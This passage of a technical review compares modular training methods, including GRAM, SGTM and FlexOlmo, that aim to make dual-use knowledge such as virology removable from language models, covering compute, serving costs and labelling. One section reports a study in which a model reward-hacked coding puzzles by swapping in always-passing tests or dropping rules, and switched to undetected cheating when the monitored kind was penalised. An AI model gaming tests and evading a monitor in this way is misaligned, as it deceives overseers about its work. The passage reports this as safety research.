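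Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, removed the need for joint training. They started with a dense model of 7 billion parameters that had been trained on 1 trillion tokens of public web text. For each new subject, such as mathematics or code, they copied the model's feed-forward blocks and placed the copies beside the originals to serve as that subject's expert. They froze the originals and the attention layers, and trained the copies and a matching entry in the router on 50 billion tokens of the new subject. Because every expert was trained to work with the same frozen model, the experts could later be combined without having been trained together. When Shi and colleagues skipped this training alongside the frozen model, the average score fell by more than 5 points.

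This arrangement suits removal well because only an expert's own weights train on its data. In one test, removing the news expert lowered the model's scores for writing news and left its other scores almost unchanged. The arrangement resembles GRAM with the sharing probability at zero, except that the isolated training comes after the general training instead of alongside it.

Whether FlexOlmo outperforms joint training depends on whether the two get equal compute or equal data. With three experts added to the public one, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 across eight groups of tests. A mixture of experts trained on everything together, with the same training compute, averaged 46.3, but it saw only half as much data because each token takes about twice as much compute to train on in that model. With all the data and twice the compute, it reached 51.5. In the same test, Branch-Train-Merge scored 43.4,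 and Branch-Train-MiX, whose final stage Shi and colleagues limited to public data, scored 40.0.

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven et al., 2026) extends the approach to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. Its method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), adds experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a 7-billion-parameter chat model. BAR averaged 49.1 across seven categories, compared with 50.5 for a dense model retrained on all the subjects together.

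Nearly all of that gap comes from code, where BAR scored 49.9 and the retrained model 59.6. Their averages over the other six categories are almost identical, at 48.95 and 49.03. The code expert scored only 50.4 before the merge, so most of the loss arose while it was training alone. Code was also where FlexOlmo did worst relative to the jointly trained model with equal compute (17.3 against 22.2), but for a different reason. A dense model trained separately on code scored 22.4, so a lack of text from other subjects can't explain FlexOlmo's loss, which must have come from freezing the shared weights or from combining the experts.

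Morrison and colleagues also found that experts did much worse when the shared layers stayed frozen through the later stages of training, as they do in FlexOlmo. BAR therefore unfreezes the embeddings during training on example answers, and unfreezes everything during reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards correct results. It then averages the shared weights of all the experts. This is a setback for a developer who wants to be able to remove a subject, because the averaged weights contain a contribution from every subject.

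*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) provides a more controlled comparison of two mixtures of experts with the same architecture, trained on the same trillion tokens. One was ordinary. In the other, all the tokens in a document were restricted to one limited pool of experts, which encouraged documents on similar subjects to use similar experts without anyone labelling the subjects. The restricted model scored slightly lower in four of the five groups of tests, including school mathematics problems (12.0 against 13.9), and slightly higher in the fifth, though Wang and colleagues describe the two models as matched.

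| Design | Separated | Joint | What the comparison holds equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexOlmo, four experts | 47.8 | 46.3 | Training compute, but the joint model saw half the data |
| FlexOlmo, built on a stronger model | 52.8 | 49.8 | Training compute, but FlexOlmo uses 2.5 times the compute to answer |
| BAR | 49.1 | 50.5 | Subjects covered, but BAR has five experts and the joint model is dense |
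| EMO | 38.9 | 39.8 | Data, architecture and active parameters |

(The EMO figures are simple averages of the five groups of tests. The scores are comparable only within a row.)

The EMO model gave up that point or so but became much easier to divide. When each model kept only the quarter of its experts most useful for a subject, the EMO model lost about 1 point and the ordinary model lost about 10. This test shows whether a few experts are enough for a subject, but a developer interested in removal needs to know whether the other experts lack it. Those experts could all retain some knowledge of the subject even if a few are enough to handle it well.

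In a smaller experiment, *KALAVAI* (2026) compares the two approaches at equal compute. Three specialists, in code, science and fiction, each trained for 2,000 steps from the same starting model, while a single model trained for 6,000 steps on a mixture of the three subjects. Joined by a router, the specialists did 0.47% better than the single model, which is nearly a tie. On its own, each specialist improved on the starting model by about 9% across the three subjects, while the single model improved by about 16%. So separate training can match joint training, but only while all the specialists are present. A profile with one specialist removed would lose that specialist's contribution.

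Except for EMO, the newer designs separate subjects only after a long period of joint training. FlexOlmo's public model was trained on 1 trillion tokens before any expert was trained on its 50 billion. By then the shared weights contained grammar, common facts and much basic reasoning, so the experts had less to learn from one another. These results support separating subjects late, but they are weak evidence of what would happen to a frontier model that kept subjects apart from the start of training. A developer who wanted to be able to remove virology would also have to keep it out of the long joint stage, and the model would then lose whatever virology might have taught it about general text.

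### When separation helps

Separate parameters can also keep subjects from interfering with each other. Multilingual models are the classic example. When developers add languages to a model of fixed size, its performance in each language eventually drops, which is called the curse of multilinguality. In 2022 Jonas Pfeiffer and colleagues introduced X-MOD, which gives every language its own modules from the start of pretraining and shares the remaining weights. They reported less interference between languages and some positive transfer. But the modules also enlarged the network, so the gain is better evidence for combining shared weights with extra capacity than for isolation alone.

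Newer evidence comes from later training stages. The jointly retrained model in the BAR comparison scored 90.4 on safety tests, and BAR scored 94.0. Morrison and colleagues think that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code weakens the safe behaviour that a single model learned earlier, whereas a separate safety expert does not change. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes how a company built its in-house model, presents a similar view. Reinforcement learning on three subjects at once required a delicate balance that the developers would have had to find again for each new capability, so they preferred to train the experts separately and merge them. This avoids some interference, but the merge blends all the experts into one set of weights, so they can no longer be removed individually.

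Training modules in isolation can cause interference when they are later used with the rest of the model. In GRAM, the core robustness setting determines how often modules take part in training on general text. With that setting at zero, the core ratio was 0.98 with every module off but 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never been trained on general text and made the model worse at it. Middle settings brought both figures to about 0.93. At the maximum, the shared weights came to depend on having a module on, and the ratio with every module off fell to 0.79.

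Adapters have a similar weakness. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, performance generally got worse when Roland and colleagues switched on more than one adapter, while GRAM's results on retained subjects stayed constant. The researchers have no clear explanation for the difference.

*Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty for whole models. Experts trained on a single subject did worse than the starting model on other subjects, and no weighting of the experts in a merge recovered all their strengths at once. Experts trained on mixtures of subjects merged far better, but this approach is of little use for removal because it puts some of each subject into every expert.

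Learning one subject can therefore improve a model's performance on another (transfer) or worsen it (interference), depending on the pair. Isolating a subject should do little harm, or even help, when it is mostly unrelated to what the developer wants to keep. Dual-use subjects are harder to isolate without hurting performance because they are closely related to useful ones.

### Which neighbouring subjects suffer

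In the biology experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the weak filter removed only the biology articles. General knowledge improved, but medicine, chemistry and environmental science got worse by the equivalent of 7% of training compute, even though the model also received extra training on them. The biology articles had evidently improved performance in these subjects more than the additional text did.

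SGTM did more harm to neighbouring subjects, with a penalty of 38% compared with 7% for the weak filter. A developer who switched from the weak filter to SGTM would therefore lose about a third of the effective training on those subjects (0.62 / 0.93 ≈ 0.67).

That difference likely arose because the SGTM model stored some medical knowledge in the parameters reserved for biology, which the developer then deleted. Lost transfer from biology articles can't explain it, because the weakly filtered model never saw those articles either. During SGTM's training, most non-biology text could also update the reserved parameters. In a separate experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled text in the unwanted language mainly updated the reserved parameters, because those had already specialised in that language. A medical article about how a virus enters a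 cell would probably update the biology parameters in the same way, so deleting them would remove part of what the model learned from it.

Some of this loss is desirable for safety. Wikipedia's classifier gave each article one main topic, so plenty of biology remained in articles labelled medicine or chemistry, and SGTM removed more of it than the weak filter did. At any given level of performance on the neighbouring subjects, the SGTM model performed worse on biology than either filtered model. The 38% therefore includes both medical knowledge that was really biology and medical knowledge that the developer would have wanted to keep, and the measurements cannot separate the two.

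Before deletion, the looser version of SGTM had a penalty of only 3% on the neighbouring subjects. This suggests that routing need not do much harm to related subjects during training, and that much of the damage may come when the developer deletes the reserved parameters. The comparison is not clean, though, because the looser version differed in several settings.

GRAM's main experiments measured performance on the separated subjects and on a broad body of general text, but didn't score medicine separately when the virology module was off. The core ratio could be near 1.0 despite a serious loss in immunology, because such a small field hardly affects an average over web pages and computer code. A developer selling to hospitals or drug companies would need a separate score for medicine before deciding whether to adopt the method.

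### Capabilities made of general skill

Entanglement imposes a limit that better engineering cannot remove. To keep a model from learning a skill, a developer must isolate or leave out all the text that teaches it. If the skill also makes the model useful elsewhere, the developer will want to keep much of that text. Filtering and routing then both fail because the model learns the skill from the text that remains. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible by any method when the target capability overlaps heavily with wanted ones.

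In their own experiments, the filtered models had never read a children's story on the removed topics, but they predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model does after 78% of its training, because they had learned to tell stories. The results were similar for real dual-use subjects. When Roland and colleagues switched off a module, the extra loss fell mainly on a small number of tokens specific to that domain, and the model could still follow the rest of the sentence.

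Deleting a module may be enough for virology, if the danger lies in particular facts and procedures, but cybersecurity is harder. GRAM's cybersecurity module was trained on research papers about security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, while the shared weights were trained on 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code, about 15% of all the text. Deleting the module therefore removes much of the specialist knowledge in those papers but leaves the ability to read and write programs. That ability matters because finding a memory error to exploit it is much the same work as finding it to fix it. Both involve tracing what a program does with its data until the step where it goes wrong. A developer could not isolate the ability to find such errors without also isolating most programming ability.

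Research suggests that ordinary mixtures of experts don't readily divide by subject on their own. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three such models on exam questions from many subjects and found that a small group of experts handled most of the processing whatever the subject. These experts seemed to handle syntax and the structure of reasoning, while the others supplied knowledge of particular subjects. A developer could delete some of the other experts and lose mostly facts, but deleting the central group would damage performance in every subject. EMO shows that training can produce a more subject-based division, although it too keeps one expert active for every token.

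Even facts can be hard to remove when general knowledge implies them. In their Wikipedia experiment, Ghosal and colleagues found that their model still got some facts right after they switched off the neurons for the only article that stated them. A model retrained without the article also got these facts right, presumably because it could infer them from related material. The removal therefore met the usual standard, which is that the model should behave as if it had never been trained on the article, but it did not remove these facts.

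A capable model can also reason from facts it never learned if they are in its prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect that an attacker could supply missing information this way, as already happens with filtered models. The attacker would first have to find the information, which may be difficult for a rare laboratory procedure and easy for a published software flaw.

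## Compute, memory and response time

Building removable modules into a model takes little extra training compute. In the GRAM experiment with 800 million parameters, the modules used the equivalent of about 1.4% of the training run, but they made the stored model about 25% larger. A developer that wants several versions of a model can also avoid whole training runs. The effect on response time is unknown, because neither Roland and colleagues nor Ghosal and colleagues timed their models. Measurements of similar systems suggest that a handful of modules would slow a server slightly and a hundred or more could slow it a lot.

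Training compute grows with the number of active parameters, while memory depends on the total number, including inactive ones. Latency, the delay a user experiences, depends on both numbers and on how the server groups users' requests.

### Keeping training compute equal

To decide how far to shorten GRAM's training to offset its extra active parameters, Roland and colleagues approximate compute as the number of tokens multiplied by the number of active parameters:

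$$F_{\text{base}} = L_{\text{base}}\,P_{\text{base}}, \qquad F_{\text{routed}} = L_{\text{core}}\,P_{\text{core}} + L_{\text{aux}}\,(P_{\text{core}} + P_{\text{aux}})$$

$$\lambda = \frac{F_{\text{base}}}{F_{\text{routed}}}$$

Here *L* is a number of tokens and *P* is a number of parameters. The shared weights process *L*_core tokens with no module on and *L*_aux tokens with a module on. Multiplying both lengths by λ makes the total compute match the ordinary model's without changing the mixture of text.

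Roland and colleagues do not report λ for the 800-million-parameter model, but their settings determine it. Each module has 49.2 million parameters. Sampling specialist text at three or four times its natural share raised it from 1% of the mixture to about 3.25%. A module was also on in a fifth of the batches of general text, or 19.35% of all batches. In total, then, a module was on about 23% of the time, and

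$$\lambda \approx \frac{800}{800 + 0.226 \times 49.2} \approx 0.986$$

The run therefore had about 1.4% fewer tokens, or roughly 220 million out of 16 billion. An ordinary model stopped at that point would have a compute ratio of about 0.986. This shortfall is smaller than the error margins in the experiments on children's stories.

The overhead is this low because the modules are off most of the time. If all four were on for every batch, λ would fall to 0.80 and the run would lose a fifth of its tokens. This matters for unlabelled text, because GRAM switches on every module for it. When Roland and colleagues tested that situation, they narrowed the core block to 95% of the ordinary width and gave each of the four modules 1.25%, so the whole network was no wider than an ordinary one. A developer can therefore offset the overhead by training on fewer tokens or by narrowing the core.

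The formula counts only arithmetic operations, and the same number of operations may take different amounts of time. Graphics processors (GPUs) handle one large matrix multiplication more efficiently than a large one plus a small one, and Roland and colleagues publish no training times. The formula also leaves out the compute a developer would use to choose GRAM's extra settings, such as how often to switch on a module for general text. Training also needs more memory, because GRAM's optimiser keeps two running averages for every parameter, so 25% more parameters means about 25% more memory for the weights and those averages.

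### Stored and active parameters

Each module has 49.2 million parameters, so four modules add 197 million to an 800-million-parameter model, an increase of about 25%. Each module is a tenth as wide as the core feed-forward block, but it adds only about 6% to the model's size because the feed-forward blocks contain about 60% of the model's parameters. In the 5-billion-parameter model, the four modules together add about 28%.

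The number of active parameters depends on the user's capability profile. With every module off, the 800-million-parameter model does no more arithmetic per token than an ordinary one. It does about 6% more with one module on and about 25% more with all four on. Members of the public would normally get the version that does the least arithmetic, and the most trusted users would get the one that does the most.

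The table compares methods for producing the five profiles in that experiment, with figures scaled so that an ordinary model equals 1. The training figures come from Roland and colleagues. The storage figures for adapters and GRAM and the figures in the last column follow from the sizes of the parts.

| Method | Training compute | Stored parameters | Active parameters with one subject on |
|---|---|---|---|
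| Data filtering | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Separate fine-tuned copies | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| MaxEnt (post-hoc unlearning) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Adapters (LoRA) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| GRAM | 1 | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Adapters are usually much smaller than this. Roland and colleagues made theirs as large as GRAM's modules for a fair comparison, but *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual size at about 1% of the model. Its typical model has 200 billion parameters and occupies about 200 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, with adapters of about 2 gigabytes each. If GRAM modules made up the same share of that model as they do at 800 million parameters, they would take about 12 gigabytes each, or 49 gigabytes for four. That is a substantial amount of GPU memory, but a second complete model would need four times as much.

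### How many versions make it worthwhile

Let *C* be the cost of one ordinary training run and *n* the number of capability profiles that a developer wants. Filtering costs *nC*. GRAM costs *C*/λ, or about 1.014*C*, if the developer restores the tokens that λ removed. Writing and testing the extra code adds an engineering cost *E*. GRAM is cheaper when

$$n > \frac{1}{\lambda} + \frac{E}{C}$$

With two profiles, GRAM would cost less than filtering if engineering were free or cost half as much as a training run. If engineering cost as much as one and a half training runs, the developer would need three profiles for GRAM to cost less. With a single profile, GRAM costs slightly more than filtering even before engineering is included.

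Weaker general performance moves the break-even point only slightly. SGTM's shortfall against the weak filter on Wikipedia implies it would need about 16% more training to catch up. A GRAM model with the same shortfall would still take less compute than filtering at two profiles, not counting engineering work. That work is likely to matter more than the shortfall, at least for the first model, since later models can reuse much of the code.

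Four modules allow at most 16 profiles, which would require 16 training runs with filtering but only one with GRAM. Few developers are likely to need all 16, though. Roland and colleagues report results for six: every module off, each module on alone, and all four on. A company with one public version and one for vetted customers would save one run by using GRAM, or half its training compute.

The saving also depends on what GRAM is compared with. Adapters produce as many combinations for the same training compute, so a developer has to choose between the two on other grounds, such as how well several subjects work together.

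Adding modules does not necessarily increase computation. When Roland and colleagues increased the number of isolated story topics from 4 to 20, the number of active parameters did not change. The core ratio, which measures general performance, stayed near 0.88, and the ratio on retained topics stayed between 0.89 and 0.91.

Removal got somewhat worse. The ratio on removed topics ranged from 0.65 to 0.74, and the ratio after a simulated attack ranged from 0.71 to 0.84. Both tended to rise with the number of topics, which Roland and colleagues attribute to the smaller amount of text available for each topic.

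Memory use also grew. Each module in the main children's-story experiment had about 1.6 million parameters. Twenty such modules would have about 32 million, more than the 26 million in the entire ordinary model. Twenty modules would also more than double the size of the 800-million-parameter model, unless the developer made the modules smaller. A developer with many modules is therefore likely to reach memory limits before training compute limits.

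### Serving users with different profiles

A server first reads the whole prompt, and the time this takes determines how long the user waits for the first word. It then generates the answer one token at a time, a stage called decoding. To avoid repeating work, it keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a cache. *MoRE* (2026), a study of models with many small experts, explains that decoding involves little arithmetic for each user, so most of the time goes into reading the weights and the cache from memory. Servers therefore handle many requests in one batch, so that a single read of the weights serves them all.

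Users with different GRAM profiles could share a batch because they all use the same core, and the server would only have to process the modules separately. In *EdgeLoRA* (2025), the server does this for adapters by gathering the requests that use the same adapter, processing them together, and returning each result to its place in the batch. The same approach should work for GRAM, whose modules also add their output to that of a shared layer.

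Alternatively, the server could run every module for every user and multiply the unwanted outputs by zero. The code would be simpler, but each decoding step would have to read all four modules. Each step would take about 25% longer if all the time went to reading weights. The slowdown would be somewhat smaller in practice because the server also reads the cache. This estimate is inferred from the sizes of the parts, since nobody has published a measurement for GRAM.

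In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed batches of 256 requests on two models while varying the number of adapters in use.

| Model | 8 adapters | 128 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (3 billion parameters) | 21.91 ms per step | 48.82 ms per step |
| Mistral-7B (7 billion parameters) | 35.72 ms per step | 80.04 ms per step |

Decoding the same number of requests took more than twice as long with 128 adapters, partly because the software was wasteful. The server reserved as much GPU work for each adapter as if that adapter were serving the whole batch, so an adapter with 10 requests would get 16 blocks of work when it needed one. When Li and colleagues matched the reservation to the largest group of requests sharing an adapter, the time spent on 128 adapters fell by about 28%.

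A GRAM server with four modules would have fewer groups than any of these tests, so it should avoid most of this slowdown. However, its modules are larger than typical adapters, and size also affects speed. Jaiswal and colleagues found that an adapter of rank 128 (the rank sets an adapter's size) took 2.7 times as long as one of rank 8 to process a prompt of 2,000 tokens. The difference was much smaller during decoding, where reading from memory takes most of the time. The comparison adapters in the 800-million-parameter GRAM experiment also had a rank of about 128.

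Large adapters can also slow down other people's requests. When Jaiswal and colleagues served the two adapters from the same copy of a 7-billion-parameter model, the slowest 5% of rank-8 requests took at least 84% longer to return their first token than they would have on a server with only rank-8 requests, because the software sized its work to the largest adapter in the batch. General users could see similar delays if their requests were batched with those of a virology laboratory, although good software might prevent this.

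Each profile could instead have its own servers. The public servers could then run with the modules deleted, which would require no extra memory or time. This would also be safer, because a software error could not switch on a deleted module. But the servers for rare profiles would often be idle. Jaiswal and colleagues examined a week of traffic at an unnamed company with more than a thousand adapters in use. On one popular model, the top five adapters received over 70% of requests, and dedicated servers for the rest would have wasted capacity.

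Adapters have an advantage over GRAM modules on dedicated servers. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out that a model serving a single adapter has no added latency, because the developer can merge the adapter's changes into the existing weights. In a post on the Alignment Science Blog, Roland and colleagues describe GRAM modules as "just additional neurons". The developer could therefore join a module to the core block as a single layer, but that layer would be 10% wider than the core block alone.

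GRAM is more convenient for users who need several subjects at once. Multi-adapter servers normally send an entire request to one adapter, even if the request calls for two kinds of expertise, so *MoLoRA* (Shah and Wagle, 2026) proposes choosing an adapter for each token. A GRAM server can switch on every module in the user's profile, so it doesn't have to choose between them while answering.

Profiles would also make cached work harder to reuse, though this too is an inference from the design. Many servers keep the cache for text that opens every conversation, such as the developer's instructions. Switching on a module in one layer changes the intermediate results in later layers, so the server would need a separate cache for each profile. If a user's profile changed during a conversation, the server would also have to rebuild the cache. Otherwise, knowledge from a module could affect the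 answers after the server had switched it off.

### Idle experts and idle modules

Designs that store each subject in an expert, such as FlexOlmo, raise the same problems on a larger scale. *CCAMoE* (2026) explains that a developer short of GPU memory can move idle experts to the server's ordinary memory. Decoding may then stall whenever a token needs one of those experts, especially if the server has few other requests to process in the meantime.

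Experts that one user doesn't need are often in use for another. *XShare* (2026) reports that a batch of 32 tokens needed 62% of the experts and a batch of 64 needed 95%, even though each token used only a few. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) argues that in moderate-sized batches, latency rises almost in proportion to the number of different experts in use, because the GPU must fetch each one's weights. *BASE* (2026) confirms a nearly linear relationship on three model architectures, with limits of 4 to 32 experts.

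A large number of experts does not always make a model slow. In *MoRE*, decoding initially slowed sharply as the number of experts grew, because standard GPU code looped over nearly all of them to find the few it needed. After that code was rewritten, models with 6 to 12 times as many experts took at most 3% longer per step than ordinary models that did the same amount of arithmetic per token. These experts were much smaller than usual, so the result doesn't show that a developer could add full-sized experts without slowing the model.

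GRAM's modules should be easier to move in and out of GPU memory than the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model may need different experts for every token, but a user's profile normally stays the same throughout a conversation, so the server could load the virology module once, when a vetted user connects. At an assumed transfer speed of 50 gigabytes per second, the hypothetical 12-gigabyte module above would take about a quarter of a second to load.

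### Choosing a source in NULLs

A NULLs model has to find the source closest to each prompt before it can answer. Ghosal and colleagues summarise each source as a list of numbers by averaging the model's representations of the tokens in that source's training text. The prompt needs its own list, and if the same network produces it, the network may have to read the prompt twice, which would delay the first word of the answer.

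For the Wikipedia model, the server would compare the prompt with some 6 million articles. If each article's list had 1,000 numbers of two bytes each (an assumed size), the lists would occupy 12 gigabytes, about six times as much as the weights of the 1-billion-parameter model at the same precision. The comparisons would take only about as much arithmetic as the model uses to process six tokens.

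These requirements nearly disappear when the sources are larger, such as a cluster of virology texts. In the Harry Potter experiment, Ghosal and colleagues sorted the web text into 5,000 clusters, so the lists would need only about 10 megabytes.

As published, Ghosal and colleagues' code for NULLs saves no arithmetic, even though only 600 of the 8,500 feed-forward neurons in each layer of the Wikipedia model are active for any one article. The code calculates the activations of all 8,500 neurons and then multiplies the unwanted ones by zero.

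A more specialised program could skip the inactive neurons, but in large batches it would still have to read most of the weights. Each article uses a random 1.25% of the pool of 8,000, so a batch of *B* questions about different articles would on average need a share of

$$1 - (1 - 0.0125)^{B}$$

of the pool. This comes to about 55% for 64 questions and 96% for 256. On a busy server, then, the saving in arithmetic might do little to shorten decoding, because the time needed to read the weights would hardly change.

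## Labels, training code and later training stages

A developer that wants removable modules has to sort its training text by subject before training and rewrite the part of the training program that updates the weights. Roland and colleagues expect that doing this in production would take significant effort and add complexity that frontier developers may prefer to avoid. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the cost or time required. In small tests, routing still worked well when labels were missing, and one detail of the training code affected performance more than the method itself did. The biggest gap in the evidence is that, as of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of whether the modules stay separate after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

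### Deciding what may need removing

Someone has to list the removable subjects and define their boundaries before training starts, and a badly drawn boundary stays in the model until the next full run. This took little work in the GRAM experiments because the labels came with the sources. The virology text came from papers in Europe PMC, a library of biomedical research, and the cybersecurity text came from three categories of a preprint server. Web pages made up 83% of the training text, and all of them counted as general text, including any about viruses.

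A frontier developer would have to look inside the web pages too, since unwanted material often sits in otherwise harmless documents, as Shilov and colleagues point out. They call good labels expensive at scale but give no price. The computing part is easy to estimate, at least roughly. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and reading a token without learning from it takes about two. If a classifier with *c* parameters reads the whole training text once, and the model has *N* active parameters, labelling costs this fraction of the training run:

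$$\frac{2c}{6N} = \frac{c}{3N}$$

A classifier with 1 billion parameters would add about 0.3% to the compute needed to train a model with 100 billion parameters. A classifier as large as the model would add a third. A sensible developer would probably use a small classifier for most documents and a large one for doubtful cases.

The specialists who write the definitions and check the results are likely to be the greater expense, because cheap classifiers make many mistakes (one for hazardous biology was right about only 44% of the documents it flagged). Even a low miss rate can leave a lot of text unlabelled. If a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens and 0.25% of them are virology (the same share as in the GRAM experiments), a classifier that misses 1% of the virology leaves 250 million tokens unlabelled. That is about six times as much virology as the 800-million-parameter GRAM model trained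 on in total.

### Training with half the labels missing

Roland and colleagues tested this problem on models with 400 million parameters by hiding the labels on half of the training text. For filtering and adapters, they treated the unlabelled half as general text. For GRAM, they switched on every module for the unlabelled half and let that text update all the weights.

GRAM had a forget ratio of 0.60 with every module off, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters, so it removed much more of the specialist knowledge. Its core ratio was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering, so a developer would lose the equivalent of about 3% of the compute used for general training in exchange for better removal.

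GRAM's shared weights probably trained on more specialist text than the filtered model did. They were updated on all the unlabelled specialist text and about half of the labelled text, or about three quarters of the total, while the filtered model trained on only the unlabelled half. GRAM's advantage must therefore come from where in the network it stored what it learned.

The researchers credit an effect called absorption, in which unlabelled specialist text mostly trains the module that already handles its subject. The module first learns some virology from labelled papers. When an unlabelled virology paper arrives, the module is on and already predicts part of it correctly, so the shared weights have less error left to learn from. If the module were off, the shared weights would have to learn everything.

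A model with two weights shows the basic effect. Suppose its prediction is the sum of a shared weight *a* and a module weight *b*, both starting at zero, and the correct answer is 1. Each update moves a weight by a small fraction of the remaining error. Labelled examples update only *b*, and unlabelled examples update both. With equal numbers of each, *b* moves twice as far as *a*, so training ends near *b* = 2/3 and *a* = 1/3. Deleting the module therefore leaves a third of the knowledge. If a filter instead removes the labelled half of the examples and misses the unlabelled half, training updates *a* alone, which eventually reaches 1.

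Shilov and colleagues found a strong version of this effect in their experiment with English and Spanish stories. They left 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the SGTM model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This comparison slightly understates the leak, because a model learns far more from the first tokens of a new language than from later ones.

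They also simulated both kinds of labelling error at all error rates. SGTM removed Spanish better than filtering at almost every setting where the classifier missed some Spanish text, and its advantage was largest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of it. Its penalty on English was largest when the classifier was accurate and shrank as the labels got worse. A developer with near-perfect labels and only one version to sell has little reason to prefer routing to filtering.

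In GRAM's half-labelled test, the researchers got good performance only with much narrower modules than usual, of about 61 neurons per layer. They measured only the version with every module off in that test, so nobody knows how well such small modules would serve a vetted virologist. SGTM's default setting, with 64 reserved neurons per layer, left the full version of the Wikipedia model very weak at biology.

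### When the missing labels follow a pattern

Hiding labels at random is the easy case because if half the virology papers lack a label, the other half still includes every kind, and the module can specialise in all of them. Real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text. For example, one trained on English journal articles might miss laboratory advice on a Russian forum. The virology module would then have no labelled examples of such advice, and the shared weights might learn it instead. The GRAM researchers list such errors as an open question on the Alignment Science Blog.

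The Wikipedia experiment is somewhat encouraging because its labeling errors were not random. The biology in medical articles was never labeled as biology, yet SGTM still removed biology better than filtering did. Shilov and colleagues found much the same pattern when they repeated the test with military history and warfare as the removed subject. However, medical articles resemble biology articles far more than forum posts resemble journal papers, so the biology in medical articles was easier to absorb.

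*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) put routing to a harder test, using it against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where a model earns reward in ways the developer did not intend. The model, Qwen3-8B, had to solve arithmetic puzzles in code and return a test with each solution. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the first of these.

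Penalising the detected cheating led the model to cheat in another way, by removing the rule in about 26% of its attempts. Routing the detected cheating into a removable adapter and then deleting the adapter left almost no cheating of any kind. But the undetected kinds hardly arose during the routed training, perhaps because the detected kind already earned full reward. Unlabelled virology text is different because it is in the training data whatever the model does.

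### Keeping each module's updates separate

Routing also complicates the optimiser, which turns gradients into parameter updates. The usual optimiser, AdamW, keeps a running average of each parameter's past gradients, so a parameter can keep changing even when its current gradient is zero. Zeroing the gradients of the shared weights therefore doesn't fully freeze them. GRAM and SGTM both use a separate optimiser for each group of parameters, so the program can skip a whole group when the current text should not update it.

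AdamW also divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. When cheating is detected, Ward and colleagues double the gradients sent to the removable adapter. The division would largely cancel a change in the gradients' overall scale, so they calculate the typical size from the gradients before routing.

A larger problem comes from gradient accumulation, a standard way to train with limited memory. The program splits each large batch into small ones, adds up their gradients, and then updates the weights once. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, each of eight GPUs processed 12 passages at a time, seven times per update, so each update used 672 passages.

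Summing the gradients causes trouble when the small batches need different routing. Suppose a virology batch gives one weight in the virology module a gradient of 4. A batch of general text, which used the module but should not update it, gives the same weight a gradient of −3. The program stores only the total, 1, and can't recover the 4. General text makes up 99% of the natural mixture, so its gradients can easily outweigh a module's few useful ones.

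One solution is to build every update from small batches that all need the same routing. This is easy to program, but it concentrates the virology data in a few updates. With the batch size and data used for 200-million-parameter models, virology at its natural share would fill about 45 of roughly 18,000 updates.

The better solution is to mix the small batches but freeze the right parameters for each one. When general text passes through a module that it should not update, the program runs the module on a detached copy of its weights. The copy holds the same numbers, so the module's output doesn't change, and the error signal still reaches earlier layers. But the program records no gradient for the original weights:

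$$y = E(x;\,\bar{\theta}), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}$$

Here θ stands for the module's weights, and the bar marks the detached copy. After all the small batches have been processed, each module's accumulated gradient comes only from text that was supposed to update it.

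Roland and colleagues compared the two solutions at 200 million parameters. The compute ratios below are relative to an ordinary model trained on mixed batches.

| Method | Small batches within an update | Core | Retain | Forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | Same routing | 0.95 | 0.76 | – |
| Ordinary model | Mixed | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| GRAM | Same routing | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| GRAM | Mixed | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.69 |
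| Adapters | Same routing | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Adapters | Mixed | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Mixing the batches instead of using the simpler grouping raised GRAM's core ratio, which measures performance on general text, from 0.94 to 0.99. It also raised the retain ratio from 0.75 to 1.11, with almost no effect on removal. The simpler grouping therefore accounted for 0.05 of the 0.06 loss on general text. A team that used it could easily blame GRAM for a loss that came mostly from its own implementation.

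The ordinary model has no modules, yet it lost nearly as much from the simpler grouping, so much of the damage probably came from training on specialist text in bursts. The researchers suspect that general text also diluted the modules' updates, but have not confirmed it. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the differences of 0.01 mean little, but the jump in retain is too large to dismiss.

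The main 800-million-parameter experiment used the simpler grouping. To compensate, the researchers sampled specialist text at three or four times its natural share, which they now think mixed batches would make unnecessary. They expect the damage to grow with the number of small batches per update, so very large models could suffer most. (A switch to mixed batches also explains an irregular result at 5 billion parameters.)

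### Fitting the method into a frontier training system

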